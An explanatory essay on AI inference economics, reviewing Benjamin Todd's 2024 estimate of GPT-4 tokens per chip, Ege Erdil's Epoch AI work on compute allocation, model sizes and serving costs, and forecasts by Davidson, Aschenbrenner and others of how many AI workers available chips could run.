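# Ege Erdil's 2024 work on AI inference, and estimates of how many AI workers the available chips could run

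## How much a chip can do: Benjamin Todd's 2024 post

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Existing chips can do only so much inference, which limits how much work AI can do. Some forecasters express this limit as a number of AI workers, where one AI worker is the amount of running AI that does as much as one person on tasks the AI can do. The number affects how much money AI companies can earn. It also affects what happens when a much better model arrives, since a company with many chips could put many copies to work at once.

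Any estimate of how many AI workers the available chips could run starts from the output of one chip. *How much AI inference can we do?*, a 2024 post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers this first step. It counts model outputs per chip but does not convert them into workers. Todd is not a specialist, and he wrote the post because he could not find an accessible explanation elsewhere. Technical advisers checked the draft. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, worked on related questions the same year, such as how developers should divide computing power between training and inference, the subject of Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

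### From chips to workers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It writes each token by making one forward pass, which is a single run of its calculation using its parameters, the numbers set by training. Each pass takes a certain number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, written FLOP/s.

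Each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass requires about 2 FLOP per parameter. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online explainer last revised in July 2026, derives this from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all of the calculation. Multiplying a matrix of F × D parameters by the data for B tokens takes 2 × B × D × F operations, or two per parameter per token. The remaining steps are small enough to leave out of a rough estimate. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for any one token. For these models, only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count towards this total.

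The general formula is then:

AI workers = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token) ÷ tokens per second that match one person

The bracket gives the tokens per second that the whole stock of chips can produce. Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised FLOP/s it achieves in practice. The final divisor is much harder to estimate, because people do not work in tokens. Even estimates of reading speed in tokens differ. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, put reading speed at about 250 words a minute and converted that to 8.33 tokens a second, which implies two tokens per word. At three quarters of a word per token, the same speed is 5.6 tokens a second, close to the figure of about 6 in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*. Neither rate measures how many tokens an AI needs to do an hour of someone's job.

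Todd's post concerns the bracket, and above all the utilisation.

### GPT-4 on an A100

Todd's worked example is OpenAI's GPT-4 running on the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so he relied on SemiAnalysis, the chip-industry research firm that published Patel and Wong's article. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), which summarised the article's leaked contents, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. Most are in 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each forward pass uses two of them. With about 55 billion shared parameters, that makes about 280 billion active parameters, which require about 560 billion FLOP per token.

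Nvidia lists the A100's speed at 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Dividing that by the 560 billion FLOP needed for each forward pass gives about 560 passes a second. Todd treats this as an upper bound, far above what a chip achieves.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can move per second, limits how fast it can run a model, because it has to move each parameter from memory to its arithmetic units before using it. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, 280 billion parameters take up 560 gigabytes. The A100 moves 2,000 gigabytes a second, enough for about 4 passes per second, which is Todd's lower bound.

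The two bounds differ by a factor of about 150, and batching explains most of the gap. A chip serving a single request has to read every active parameter for each token and uses each one only once per read. It cannot work ahead, because each token depends on the one before. When the chip serves many requests together, it can read a parameter once and apply it to all of them. Reading then takes about as long as before, while the arithmetic grows with the batch size. At some batch size, the reading and the arithmetic take equally long. In this simple picture, that size equals the ratio of Todd's bounds, which is about 156 requests for the A100. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives 295 for the same calculation on Nvidia's later H100 with 8-bit numbers.

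Operators cannot get 560 tokens a second just by filling the batch, though. GPT-4 is too big for one chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, put it at 1,831 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so dozens of chips have to share the model and pass intermediate results to each other. Users also want quick answers, which works against large batches and makes some ways of dividing the model inefficient. In Patel and Nishball's simulation of GPT-4 on H200 chips, raising the speed for each user from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens a second cut total output per chip by some 23%, because the work on each layer of the model then had to spread beyond one eight-chip server, over a slower network. Todd also noted, but set aside, a complication from the mixture of experts. Different requests in a batch use different experts, so the chips read far more than 280 billion parameters.

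To estimate the real figure, Todd used a SemiAnalysis calculation that a cluster of 128 A100s produces a million GPT-4 tokens for $4.90 of computing, assuming fairly high use and a context of about 8,000 tokens. If an A100 rents for $1 an hour, the cluster costs $128 an hour and must produce 128 ÷ 4.9, or about 26 million, tokens an hour. That is roughly 60 tokens per chip per second, which is 10% of the upper bound and 15 times the lower one. That 10% is also well below the utilisation of about 33% that Todd gives for training, so the same chips would deliver fewer FLOP per second in inference than in training.

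The number of chips cancels out of this calculation, leaving the hourly price of a chip, which Todd assumed, divided by the cost per token. If SemiAnalysis had assumed the A100 cost $1.50 an hour, the same $4.90 would imply 85 tokens a second. The 10% figure is perhaps accurate to within a factor of two, and it applies to one model at one context length.

### Newer chips and later models

Todd extended the estimate to the chips that followed. He had a similar SemiAnalysis figure for the H100, which he later summarised as about 15% of the upper bound. For the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, he guessed 1.7 times the H100's output after looking at some performance comparisons. For the B200 he used Patel and Nishball's range of roughly 4 to 7 times the H100. Multiplied out for GPT-4 with 16-bit numbers, these ratios give the following tokens per second for each chip:

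| Chip | FLOP/s (trillions) | Bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Upper bound | Lower bound | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 560 | 4 | 60 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.4 | 1,770 | 6 | 265 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 1,770 | 9 | 450 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 4,020 | 14 | 1,100–1,900 |

Todd wrote that inference output per chip had risen about 20 times in five years, while FLOP/s had risen 8 times. He put the difference down at least partly to memory bandwidth. Bandwidth rose only fourfold from the A100 to the B200, so it can't explain all of the difference. Larger memory, which allows larger batches, and faster links between chips must each account for some of the rest. Some may also come from combining estimates based on different assumptions. Todd pointed out that the A100 figure assumed a context of about 8,000 tokens, while the comparison with the B200 assumed 32,000 tokens of input.

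How much faster a newer chip runs depends a good deal on the workload. Nvidia had advertised its GB200 system, built from the same generation of chips as the B200, as 30 times faster than the H200. Patel and Nishball found that it was about 18 times faster when both used the same number format, in a test with 32,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and a five-second limit on the wait for the first token. With 512 input and 2,000 output tokens, it was less than 8 times faster.

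Later measurements put the B200 near the bottom of Todd's range. In SemiAnalysis's 2026 benchmarks on Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters, the B200 processed 3.5 times as many tokens per second as the H100 when each user received 38 tokens per second, and 4.4 times as many when each user received 78. Serving each user at the faster rate lowered the H100's total output from 1,848 to 877 tokens per second.

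Todd expected a chip's token output to be inversely proportional to a model's active parameters, so a model ten times as large would yield about a tenth as many tokens. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had claimed that output falls more slowly than that; Todd was not sure why, but guessed that larger models leave more room for optimisation. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could roughly double output, since each parameter takes half the space and the chip does twice as many operations a second. Better ways of dividing work among chips could raise utilisation, though probably not above about 50%. The "memory wall" could limit these gains, because memory bandwidth had for years grown more slowly than FLOP/s, and Todd thought its recent catching-up would prove temporary. Patel and Nishball shared the worry, and noted that FLOP/s had again outgrown bandwidth in the step to the B200's generation.

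Changes in the models could matter more than any of this. Developers can train a smaller model on more data, so that it needs less computation to run, or build a mixture of experts that uses a smaller fraction of its parameters. Todd wrote that GPT-4 uses about a tenth of its parameters on a typical pass, though by the figures he cited it is closer to a sixth. His best example was a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to GPT-4's performance with about a tenth as many active parameters. By the formula, that change alone multiplies each chip's output by ten, which is half the gain he found from five years of hardware improvements.

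### Input and output tokens

All of these figures are for output tokens. To account for input, Todd passed on an adviser's rule of thumb to add input and output tokens together, so that a request with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens counts as 1,050 forward passes. A commenter on the post objected that this works for FLOP but not for the time a chip takes, because chips handle input and output tokens very differently.

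Reading the input is called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel, and a single long prompt makes a large enough batch to keep the arithmetic units busy. In decoding, the chip writes the output one token at a time. For each new token it must also read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every earlier token in that conversation. Batching does not spread these reads across conversations, because each conversation has its own cache.

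*How fast can an LLM go?* uses the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two H100s, with 64 users who each send 1,024 tokens and receive 1,024. Each decoding step reads 69 gigabytes of parameters and 16 gigabytes of cache, and takes about 13 milliseconds. At best, the chips read one user's prompt in 37 milliseconds and write replies of the same length to all 64 users in 13 seconds. If the conversations were eight times as long, the cache would grow to 129 gigabytes. The cache and parameters would then exceed the two chips' 160 gigabytes of memory, so the operator would have to serve fewer users at once. Real systems mostly reach between 20% and 50% of the theoretical performance calculated this way.

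The commenter had measured the gap using Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, with long prompts and standard software. The system read about 100,000 input tokens a second and wrote about 3,200. The commenter called the input figure close to full utilisation, but counted only one FLOP per parameter. At the usual two, eight H100s could read at most about 57,000 tokens a second with 16-bit numbers and 113,000 with 8-bit ones, so the measurement makes sense only if the system used 8-bit numbers or skipped part of the work by reusing stored results. The output figure was probably low because the commenter had not tuned the system. The ratio of 30 to 1 is therefore only an illustration, but reading is clearly faster than writing.

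The commenter also criticised the lower bound, which Todd calculated by dividing bandwidth by model size. That method assumes one request at a time, which no large operator would do, and ignores the cache, which is often the bottleneck. A model design that shrinks the cache would raise output considerably without changing Todd's lower bound. Todd took his final figure from SemiAnalysis, not from the bounds. The commenter thought that figure was reasonable for output tokens but much too low for input tokens, where utilisation was more likely to be 50% to 75% than 15%. For output, the commenter suggested halving the upper bound if an error of three to five times was acceptable.

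Todd agreed that the lower bound was loose, asked for a better rule of thumb, and said he would add a note that input tokens can come much closer to the upper bound. The exchange doesn't undermine his estimate for output, but it does show that adding input and output tokens together is a poor measure of chip time. At the commenter's measured rates, the 1,000 input tokens in Todd's example would occupy the eight chips for 10 milliseconds and the 50 output tokens for about 16. Applying the output rate to all 1,050 tokens would give 328 milliseconds, nearly 13 times the combined 26. This error matters most for AI agents, the workers these estimates are meant to count, because they may read far more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates prefill, the processing of input tokens, separately.

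## What Erdil published on inference in 2024

Todd's post deals with the output of one chip. Ege Erdil's work from the same year bears on other terms of the worker formula: how many chips are free for inference, how much computation a token takes, and how much computing power matches one person. He published a report in March 2024 and started Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, Gradient Updates, that December. According to *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024), the first issue, of 6 December, covered US export controls on advanced chips and their effect on Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy AI models. The March report and the three later December issues contain no count of AI workers, but they include several of the numbers needed for one.

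### How many chips are free for inference

Erdil's March report for Epoch AI started from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. One training run therefore took about as much computation as inference on 30 trillion tokens, close to a year of OpenAI's output.

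Erdil argued that this was no coincidence, because developers can often get the same performance by using more computing for training and less for inference, or the reverse. He relied on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that a typical technique cuts one of the two about tenfold and raises the other by somewhat more than tenfold. Erdil treated the two factors as equal. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. Using ten times as much for training cuts inference tenfold, so the total falls from 101 units to 20.

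Suppose a developer uses T computing for training and I for inference, and can divide I by 10^α without losing performance by multiplying T by 10^β. A small step of size s along this exchange changes the total to 10^(βs) × T + 10^(−αs) × I. At the split that minimizes the total, a tiny step in either direction leaves it unchanged, which requires βT = αI. Inference's share of the total is then β/(α + β), which is half when α = β.

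The best split of compute between training and inference stays fairly even if the two do not trade one for one. Drawing many answers and keeping the best, when answers are easy to check, can cut training compute by up to three orders of magnitude in exchange for six more of inference compute. If that rate held throughout, inference would take a third of total compute. Training a smaller model on more data adds about 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute and saves 0.7 of inference compute, a rate that would give inference 63%. Training or inference would get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate were above ten or below a tenth, and no rate in the survey comes close to either.

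The argument fails if developers use every technique for trading more training compute for less inference compute, and inference still takes most of their compute. Erdil also assumed that developers know in advance how much demand there will be for a model. T covers only the run that produces the model, so it leaves out the chips used for research experiments and abandoned runs. For a count of AI workers, the result suggests that roughly half of the compute is available for inference, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the other terms.

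### How large the models are

FLOP per token depends on a model's size, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (13 December 2024), Erdil inferred the sizes of their models from prices and serving speeds. The largest models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and on that trend would have had close to 10 trillion by late 2024. Erdil concluded that frontier models had instead shrunk to roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size.

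Some of the evidence came from models that anyone can download. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. For the closed models, Erdil compared these figures:

| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
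| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

An internal Epoch model calculated how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. Only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second. Allowing for OpenAI's markup, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but thought this could easily be off by a factor of two.

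Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was harder to estimate. With a very well-tuned system, Anthropic might have been able to serve a model as large as the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but without making a profit. Erdil guessed 400 billion parameters, assuming a large markup and taking into account that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. The guess depends heavily on the markup, since Sonnet could have been several times larger if Anthropic was selling it close to cost.

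If GPT-4o kept GPT-4's proportions, it would use about 34 billion parameters per token, and a chip could generate roughly eight times as many tokens with it as with GPT-4. An estimate of how many AI workers could run in late 2024 would be too low by a factor of about eight if it used GPT-4's size.

Erdil gave four reasons for the shrinkage:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made inference a larger part of the bill. Developers responded by training small models on extra data, and by distillation, which means training a small model to match a large one.
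- Developers changed their rule for dividing training compute between parameters and data. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured large models, while the "Chinchilla" laws that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 favoured smaller models and more data.
- Reasoning methods made speed more valuable. Reading speed is fast enough for a chatbot, but not for a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees.
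- Developers had begun to generate training data with AI. This allowed them to put more computing into each training token without enlarging the model.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to Chinchilla scaling could happen only once and very small models probably can't do everything, however good their data. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

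Few companies disclose model sizes, so there is little evidence on the 80% forecast. One exception is Elon Musk's company xAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported Musk's statement that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That puts both 2025 models at 3 trillion, well above GPT-4. Alan D. Thompson, who compiles data on model sizes, describes a method for estimating the size of closed models that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. It tests how many facts a model can recall and compares the result with 89 open models of known size. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and even the low end exceeds GPT-4. But GPT-5.5 is later than the models Erdil had in mind, and the estimate holds only if closed models store facts about as densely as open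 ones. The forecast was right about xAI and probably right about the direction, but whether it held for "most" models is still unknown.

The 60% forecast covers the three years to 2028. xAI's models have grown slowly so far. In July 2026, Musk announced 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, and both are smaller than Grok 4. A tenfold rise from Grok 3 would mean 30 trillion parameters, just above the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5.

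Erdil expected slow growth, but not because of hardware. He estimated that existing chips could serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, an hour of continuous output would cost $108 to $216. He doubted that many customers would pay this, mainly because it approached the cost of hiring a person for the task. He expected models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, to win most of the market, though he had little confidence in this guess.

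### Why active parameters understate the cost

Readers asked Erdil how price and speed could reveal a model's total size, not just its active parameters. In Epoch AI's 20 December issue, he answered that active parameters set the cost only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Arithmetic is the bottleneck in prefill and in decoding when users can wait, but not in fast decoding.

An operator can speed up decoding by spreading the model over more chips, but the extra communication also takes time. Erdil's example is Llama 3.3 70B on eight H100s. With a batch of 300 requests, the size at which arithmetic and memory reads take equally long, the arithmetic takes about 5 milliseconds per token and part of the communication takes another 2.7. The hosting company Fireworks was already serving the model at about 5 milliseconds per token in total, so it must have been using much smaller batches. With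 batches that small, memory reads are the bottleneck, and having few active parameters no longer helps much.

Todd had set aside the complication that a batch of requests uses many different experts. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gave a formula for the fraction used. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of b requests uses a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. GPT-4 uses 2 of 16 experts, so s is 8. One request uses an eighth of the experts, eight requests use about two-thirds, and 32 use nearly 99%.

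Erdil then asked, for each source of cost, how large an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have to be to cost as much as GPT-4:

| Source of cost | Equivalent dense model (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 |
| Reading parameters from memory | 1,800 |
| Number of layers, which run one after another | 400 |
| Moving data between chips | 635 |
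| Attention, the part that looks back at earlier tokens | 300 |

The 635 billion figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with a dense model of the same depth and total size, 1.8 trillion parameters. The dense model would be four times as wide as each of GPT-4's experts. GPT-4 sends data for two experts, so it moves half as much data as the dense model would. Erdil assumes that data movement grows with the two-thirds power of a dense model's size, so halving it corresponds to a model 2.8 times smaller.

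For fast decoding with short contexts, he ignored arithmetic and attention and assumed that memory and the network matter equally. He gave memory a weight of one half. Network time depends on both the layers and data movement, so he gave each a quarter. The weighted geometric mean, in billions of parameters, is 1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25, or about 950. GPT-4 thus costs as much to run as a dense model with three and a half times GPT-4's active parameter count.

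The weights are a matter of judgement. Counting memory alone would give 1.8 trillion, and counting the network alone would give about 500 billion. Erdil's general rule of thumb, which uses only the total size and the numbers of experts, gives about 820 billion for GPT-4. All three figures are well above 275 billion, so the correction is clearly upward, though its size is uncertain.

Todd's 10% for the A100 already accounts for the effect of a mixture of experts, because he derived it from a cost figure for GPT-4 itself. Applying this correction to his figure in the worker formula would count that effect twice. The correction is needed when someone applies a utilisation figure from a dense model to a mixture of experts.

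### Speed against cost

Erdil's June 2025 paper made the cost model public, with its code. For a given model and chip, it calculates the time to write one token as

time per token = communication time + the larger of (memory-reading time, arithmetic time)

The program tries different numbers of chips, batch sizes and ways of dividing the work, and finds the fastest arrangement at each cost. With more chips, memory reads and arithmetic take less time but communication between chips takes more, so past a certain point adding chips makes a model slower. In a simplified version of the calculation, GPT-4 needs 173 H100s to reach its top speed of 56 tokens a second per user.

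Communication delay is the main obstacle to fast decoding with short contexts. In each layer, the chips have to combine their partial results about four times, and each exchange can take tens of microseconds even when it carries little data. Doubling memory bandwidth therefore cuts the time per token by only about 20%. Erdil checked this against Groq's chips, which have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3.3, but served models only two to three times faster.

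The same calculation relates speed to model size. The minimum time per token grows with the two-thirds power of the number of layers and the cube root of the number of parameters. In dense models, the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters, so the time grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, and a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens a second, a 70-billion-parameter model should run at 135 and a 405-billion-parameter model at 56, consistent with the speeds that leading providers achieved.

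Operators have to trade speed against cost. Erdil found that actual offers made sense if buyers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. The table below shows some of the paper's recommended arrangements, which assume a slightly stronger preference for speed and H100s at $2 an hour. The last column is the chip's price divided by the cost per token.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size | Tokens per second for each chip |
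|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 2,060 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 510 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 120 |

GPT-4 has fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but at the same speed, each chip running GPT-4 generates less than a third as many tokens. The 16-bit format explains some of the gap, and GPT-4's much larger total size explains much of the rest. The 120 tokens a second is also less than half of Todd's figure of 265 for GPT-4 on an H100, and corresponds to a utilisation of about 7%, compared with his 15%. Erdil's arrangement favours speed, which may explain part of the difference. If nobody is waiting for an AI worker's output, it could run more slowly in larger batches, and the same chips would then support more workers.

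All four rows assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. With 80% of the drafts accepted, this raised the speed of the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and increased the cost per token by about 12%. The method doesn't reduce the large model's arithmetic, because that model still has to process every token.

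The paper supports the commenter who objected to Todd's treatment of input tokens. Erdil expected utilisation of 50% or more in prefill, three to five times as high as in decoding at practical speeds. Long contexts slow decoding further. With 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes of key-value cache for each token it generates. An H100 that did nothing but read this cache could generate only about 92 tokens a second, at a cost of $6.06 per million. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much for each token of context, so model design matters a great deal for agents that work through long documents.

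Erdil wrote that the model fits many observations without adjustment. That is mostly fair, though he chose the value of speed to match the market. The model also reproduced the leading provider's speed and price for Llama 3 70B only after he added speculative decoding. It is plausible that the provider used this technique, but he inferred it from the mismatch.

### The brain as a measure of one worker

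The remaining term is the number of tokens per second needed to match one person. The 27 December issue suggests comparing computing power directly instead of measuring this number. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) started from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second. Treating each firing as about one multiplication and addition gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, similar to an H100.

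If one AI worker needed computing power in that range, each H100 could run between a tenth of a worker and ten workers. Erdil did not do this division, and he spent much of the issue explaining why it would mislead. AI systems already used at least as much computing power as the brain, and far more data, but still could not do many things people can, so the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. Memory is also a problem, because at one byte per synapse the brain holds 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

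Erdil wrote mainly about which tasks the brain does efficiently. Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people find effortless, are hard. Erdil's explanation was that evolution had a very long time to improve seeing and moving, which are old skills and important for survival, while language and abstract reasoning are too recent to have been improved as much. As a rough test, he suggested that if the best people are far better at a task than the median person with the same training, evolution has probably not optimised it much, and AI should automate it sooner.

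By this reasoning, he expected early automation of software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, writing, digital art, and much of what senior managers do, though he thought people would keep the management jobs themselves. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. A single ratio of chips to workers therefore can't hold across the economy, because an H100 might do the work of several people in one occupation and none in another.

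In March 2025, Erdil (2025) took the comparison further in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He listed what should be enough to build a system that can do any cognitive task a person can: 10^15 FLOP/s to run it, 10^24 FLOP to train it, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers lacked only the algorithm. A deliberately cautious calculation gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but Erdil thought the true chance was significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power in both training and inference. He expected the first human-level systems to work this way, in which case each would need more computing power than a brain, and probably more than one H100.

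## Worker counts in takeoff and growth forecasts

Several forecasters estimated how many AI workers the available chips could run, though Erdil did not. Most of them were studying "takeoff", a period in which AI systems would do the research that improves AI, so that progress could speed up sharply. The size of the speed-up depends partly on how many AI researchers a company could run when its models first match human researchers. A few hundred would change little at first, but millions would give the company far more research labour than the whole field employs today. In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, the audio edition of a blog about AI's future, Cotra and Piper summarise one post's claim that a lab with AI able to replace all its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times.

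Forecasters also estimate how fast this workforce would grow afterwards. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* cites a conservative estimate by Forethought, a research group, that total research capability would grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 10 million in ten years.

### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made an early count in a post on the same blog. He reasoned that a company can run a model on the chips that trained it, so he estimated the company's computing power from the size of the training run. He put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

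He then estimated the FLOP needed to generate each token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run of that size suits a model with about 500 billion parameters. Running such a model takes 10^12 FLOP per token, so the training chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that a person's writing, speaking and thinking add up to 10 tokens a second, which he considered an overestimate. At that rate, the chips could run 300,000 copies of the model.

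Davidson counted copies of GPT-4 producing text at a person's pace rather than workers, since GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. His arithmetic holds up fairly well against Todd's later figures. At 33% utilisation in training, 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 29,000 A100s. At 60 tokens a second per chip, these would support about 175,000 copies. Davidson's count is less than twice that, partly because two errors offset each other. He raised the count by assuming that chips do as many FLOP per second in inference as in training, and lowered it by giving GPT-4 almost twice its reported number of active parameters.

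For later models, Davidson assumed ten times the parameters and ten times the data in each generation. Training then takes 100 times as much computing, while generating each token takes only ten times as much. If training lasts as long as before, the company needs 100 times as many chips and can run ten times as many copies with each generation, which gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Under these assumptions, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote in October 2024 that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it.

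The result depends heavily on how much computing human-level AI will need. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, Davidson considered a case where such a system takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run. A world able to train it would have so many chips that a tenth of a year's computing could run about 3 trillion AI researchers.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, reached a much higher number for 2027 in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, published in June 2024. He based his estimate on prices instead of FLOP. He expected tens of millions of A100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in A100 chips), at about $1 an hour each. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, or 33,000 tokens per dollar, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner guessed that a person thinks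 at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The chips would then match nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if half the chips went to experiments.

Two of his inputs are lower than the other estimates by similar factors, but they have opposite effects on the worker count. He assumed that an A100 produces about 9 tokens a second, because he used a retail price that included OpenAI's markup, whereas Todd estimated 60 for the larger original GPT-4. He also assumed that matching a person takes only 1.7 tokens a second, a sixth of Davidson's rate.

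The larger gap between Aschenbrenner's and Davidson's forecasts comes from the cost of running future models. Aschenbrenner assumed that a token from a human-level model in 2027 would cost about the same as one from GPT-4 Turbo. He first noted that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. His second argument used "effective compute", which is physical computing multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Under Chinchilla scaling, a hundredfold rise in effective compute makes a model ten times as large. He thought algorithms supplied about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of ten here. If those gains reduce the compute needed for inference as much as for training, they offset the increase in model size, and the cost per token stays about the same.

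Aschenbrenner acknowledged that gains in training efficiency do not always carry over to inference. The shrinking of frontier models that Erdil inferred in December 2024 is consistent with the assumption that inference costs stay flat. The later growth in model size is evidence against it, unless better software offset that growth. Aschenbrenner allowed for longer reasoning by assuming each worker uses 100 tokens a minute, but his count would fall to a tenth if an AI needed ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same answer.

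He also wanted these researchers to run faster than people. He cited AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that an operator can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, he turned 100 million researchers at 5 times human speed into about 1 million at 100 times. But his own calculation gives 100 million human-equivalents, or 20 million copies at 5 times human speed. Steinhardt's rule turns those into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, with a fifth of the original total output.

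### Five ways to count

In November 2024, participants in a course run by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, compared several methods of estimating how many AI workers the available chips could run. They considered a scenario where AI progress stalls at about human level, perhaps because of a war over chip supplies or a government ban. AI's effect on the economy would then depend largely on the number of copies running.

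They took Epoch AI's projections of the largest possible training runs and divided by 100 days to get each developer's FLOP/s. Erdil's March 2024 finding on the even split between training and inference supplied the next step. If a company uses half its chips for training, it has an equal number free for inference, and twice that if training stops. For the output of one person, they used four rates between 1.16 tokens a second, a typical typing speed, and 13.3, which is Davidson's rate read as 10 words a second. Their main results for a single developer in 2030 were:

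| Method | Main assumption | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | FLOP per token rises in proportion to training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | 7,800–90,000 |
| Flat cost | FLOP per token stays at its 2024 level | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | One worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chip output | An H100 produces 2.56 tokens a second | 20–225 million |

Under the first method, the number of chips and the cost per token both rise in proportion to training compute, so the worker count is the same however large the training run is. The participants found this method the least convincing. Their flat-cost figure scales up an estimate of ChatGPT's traffic rather than of what OpenAI's chips could produce. They put traffic at 780 billion tokens a day, nearly six times the 100 billion words, or about 133 billion tokens, that Altman had reported earlier that year. Use had probably grown in between,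 but the traffic estimate could easily be several times too high.

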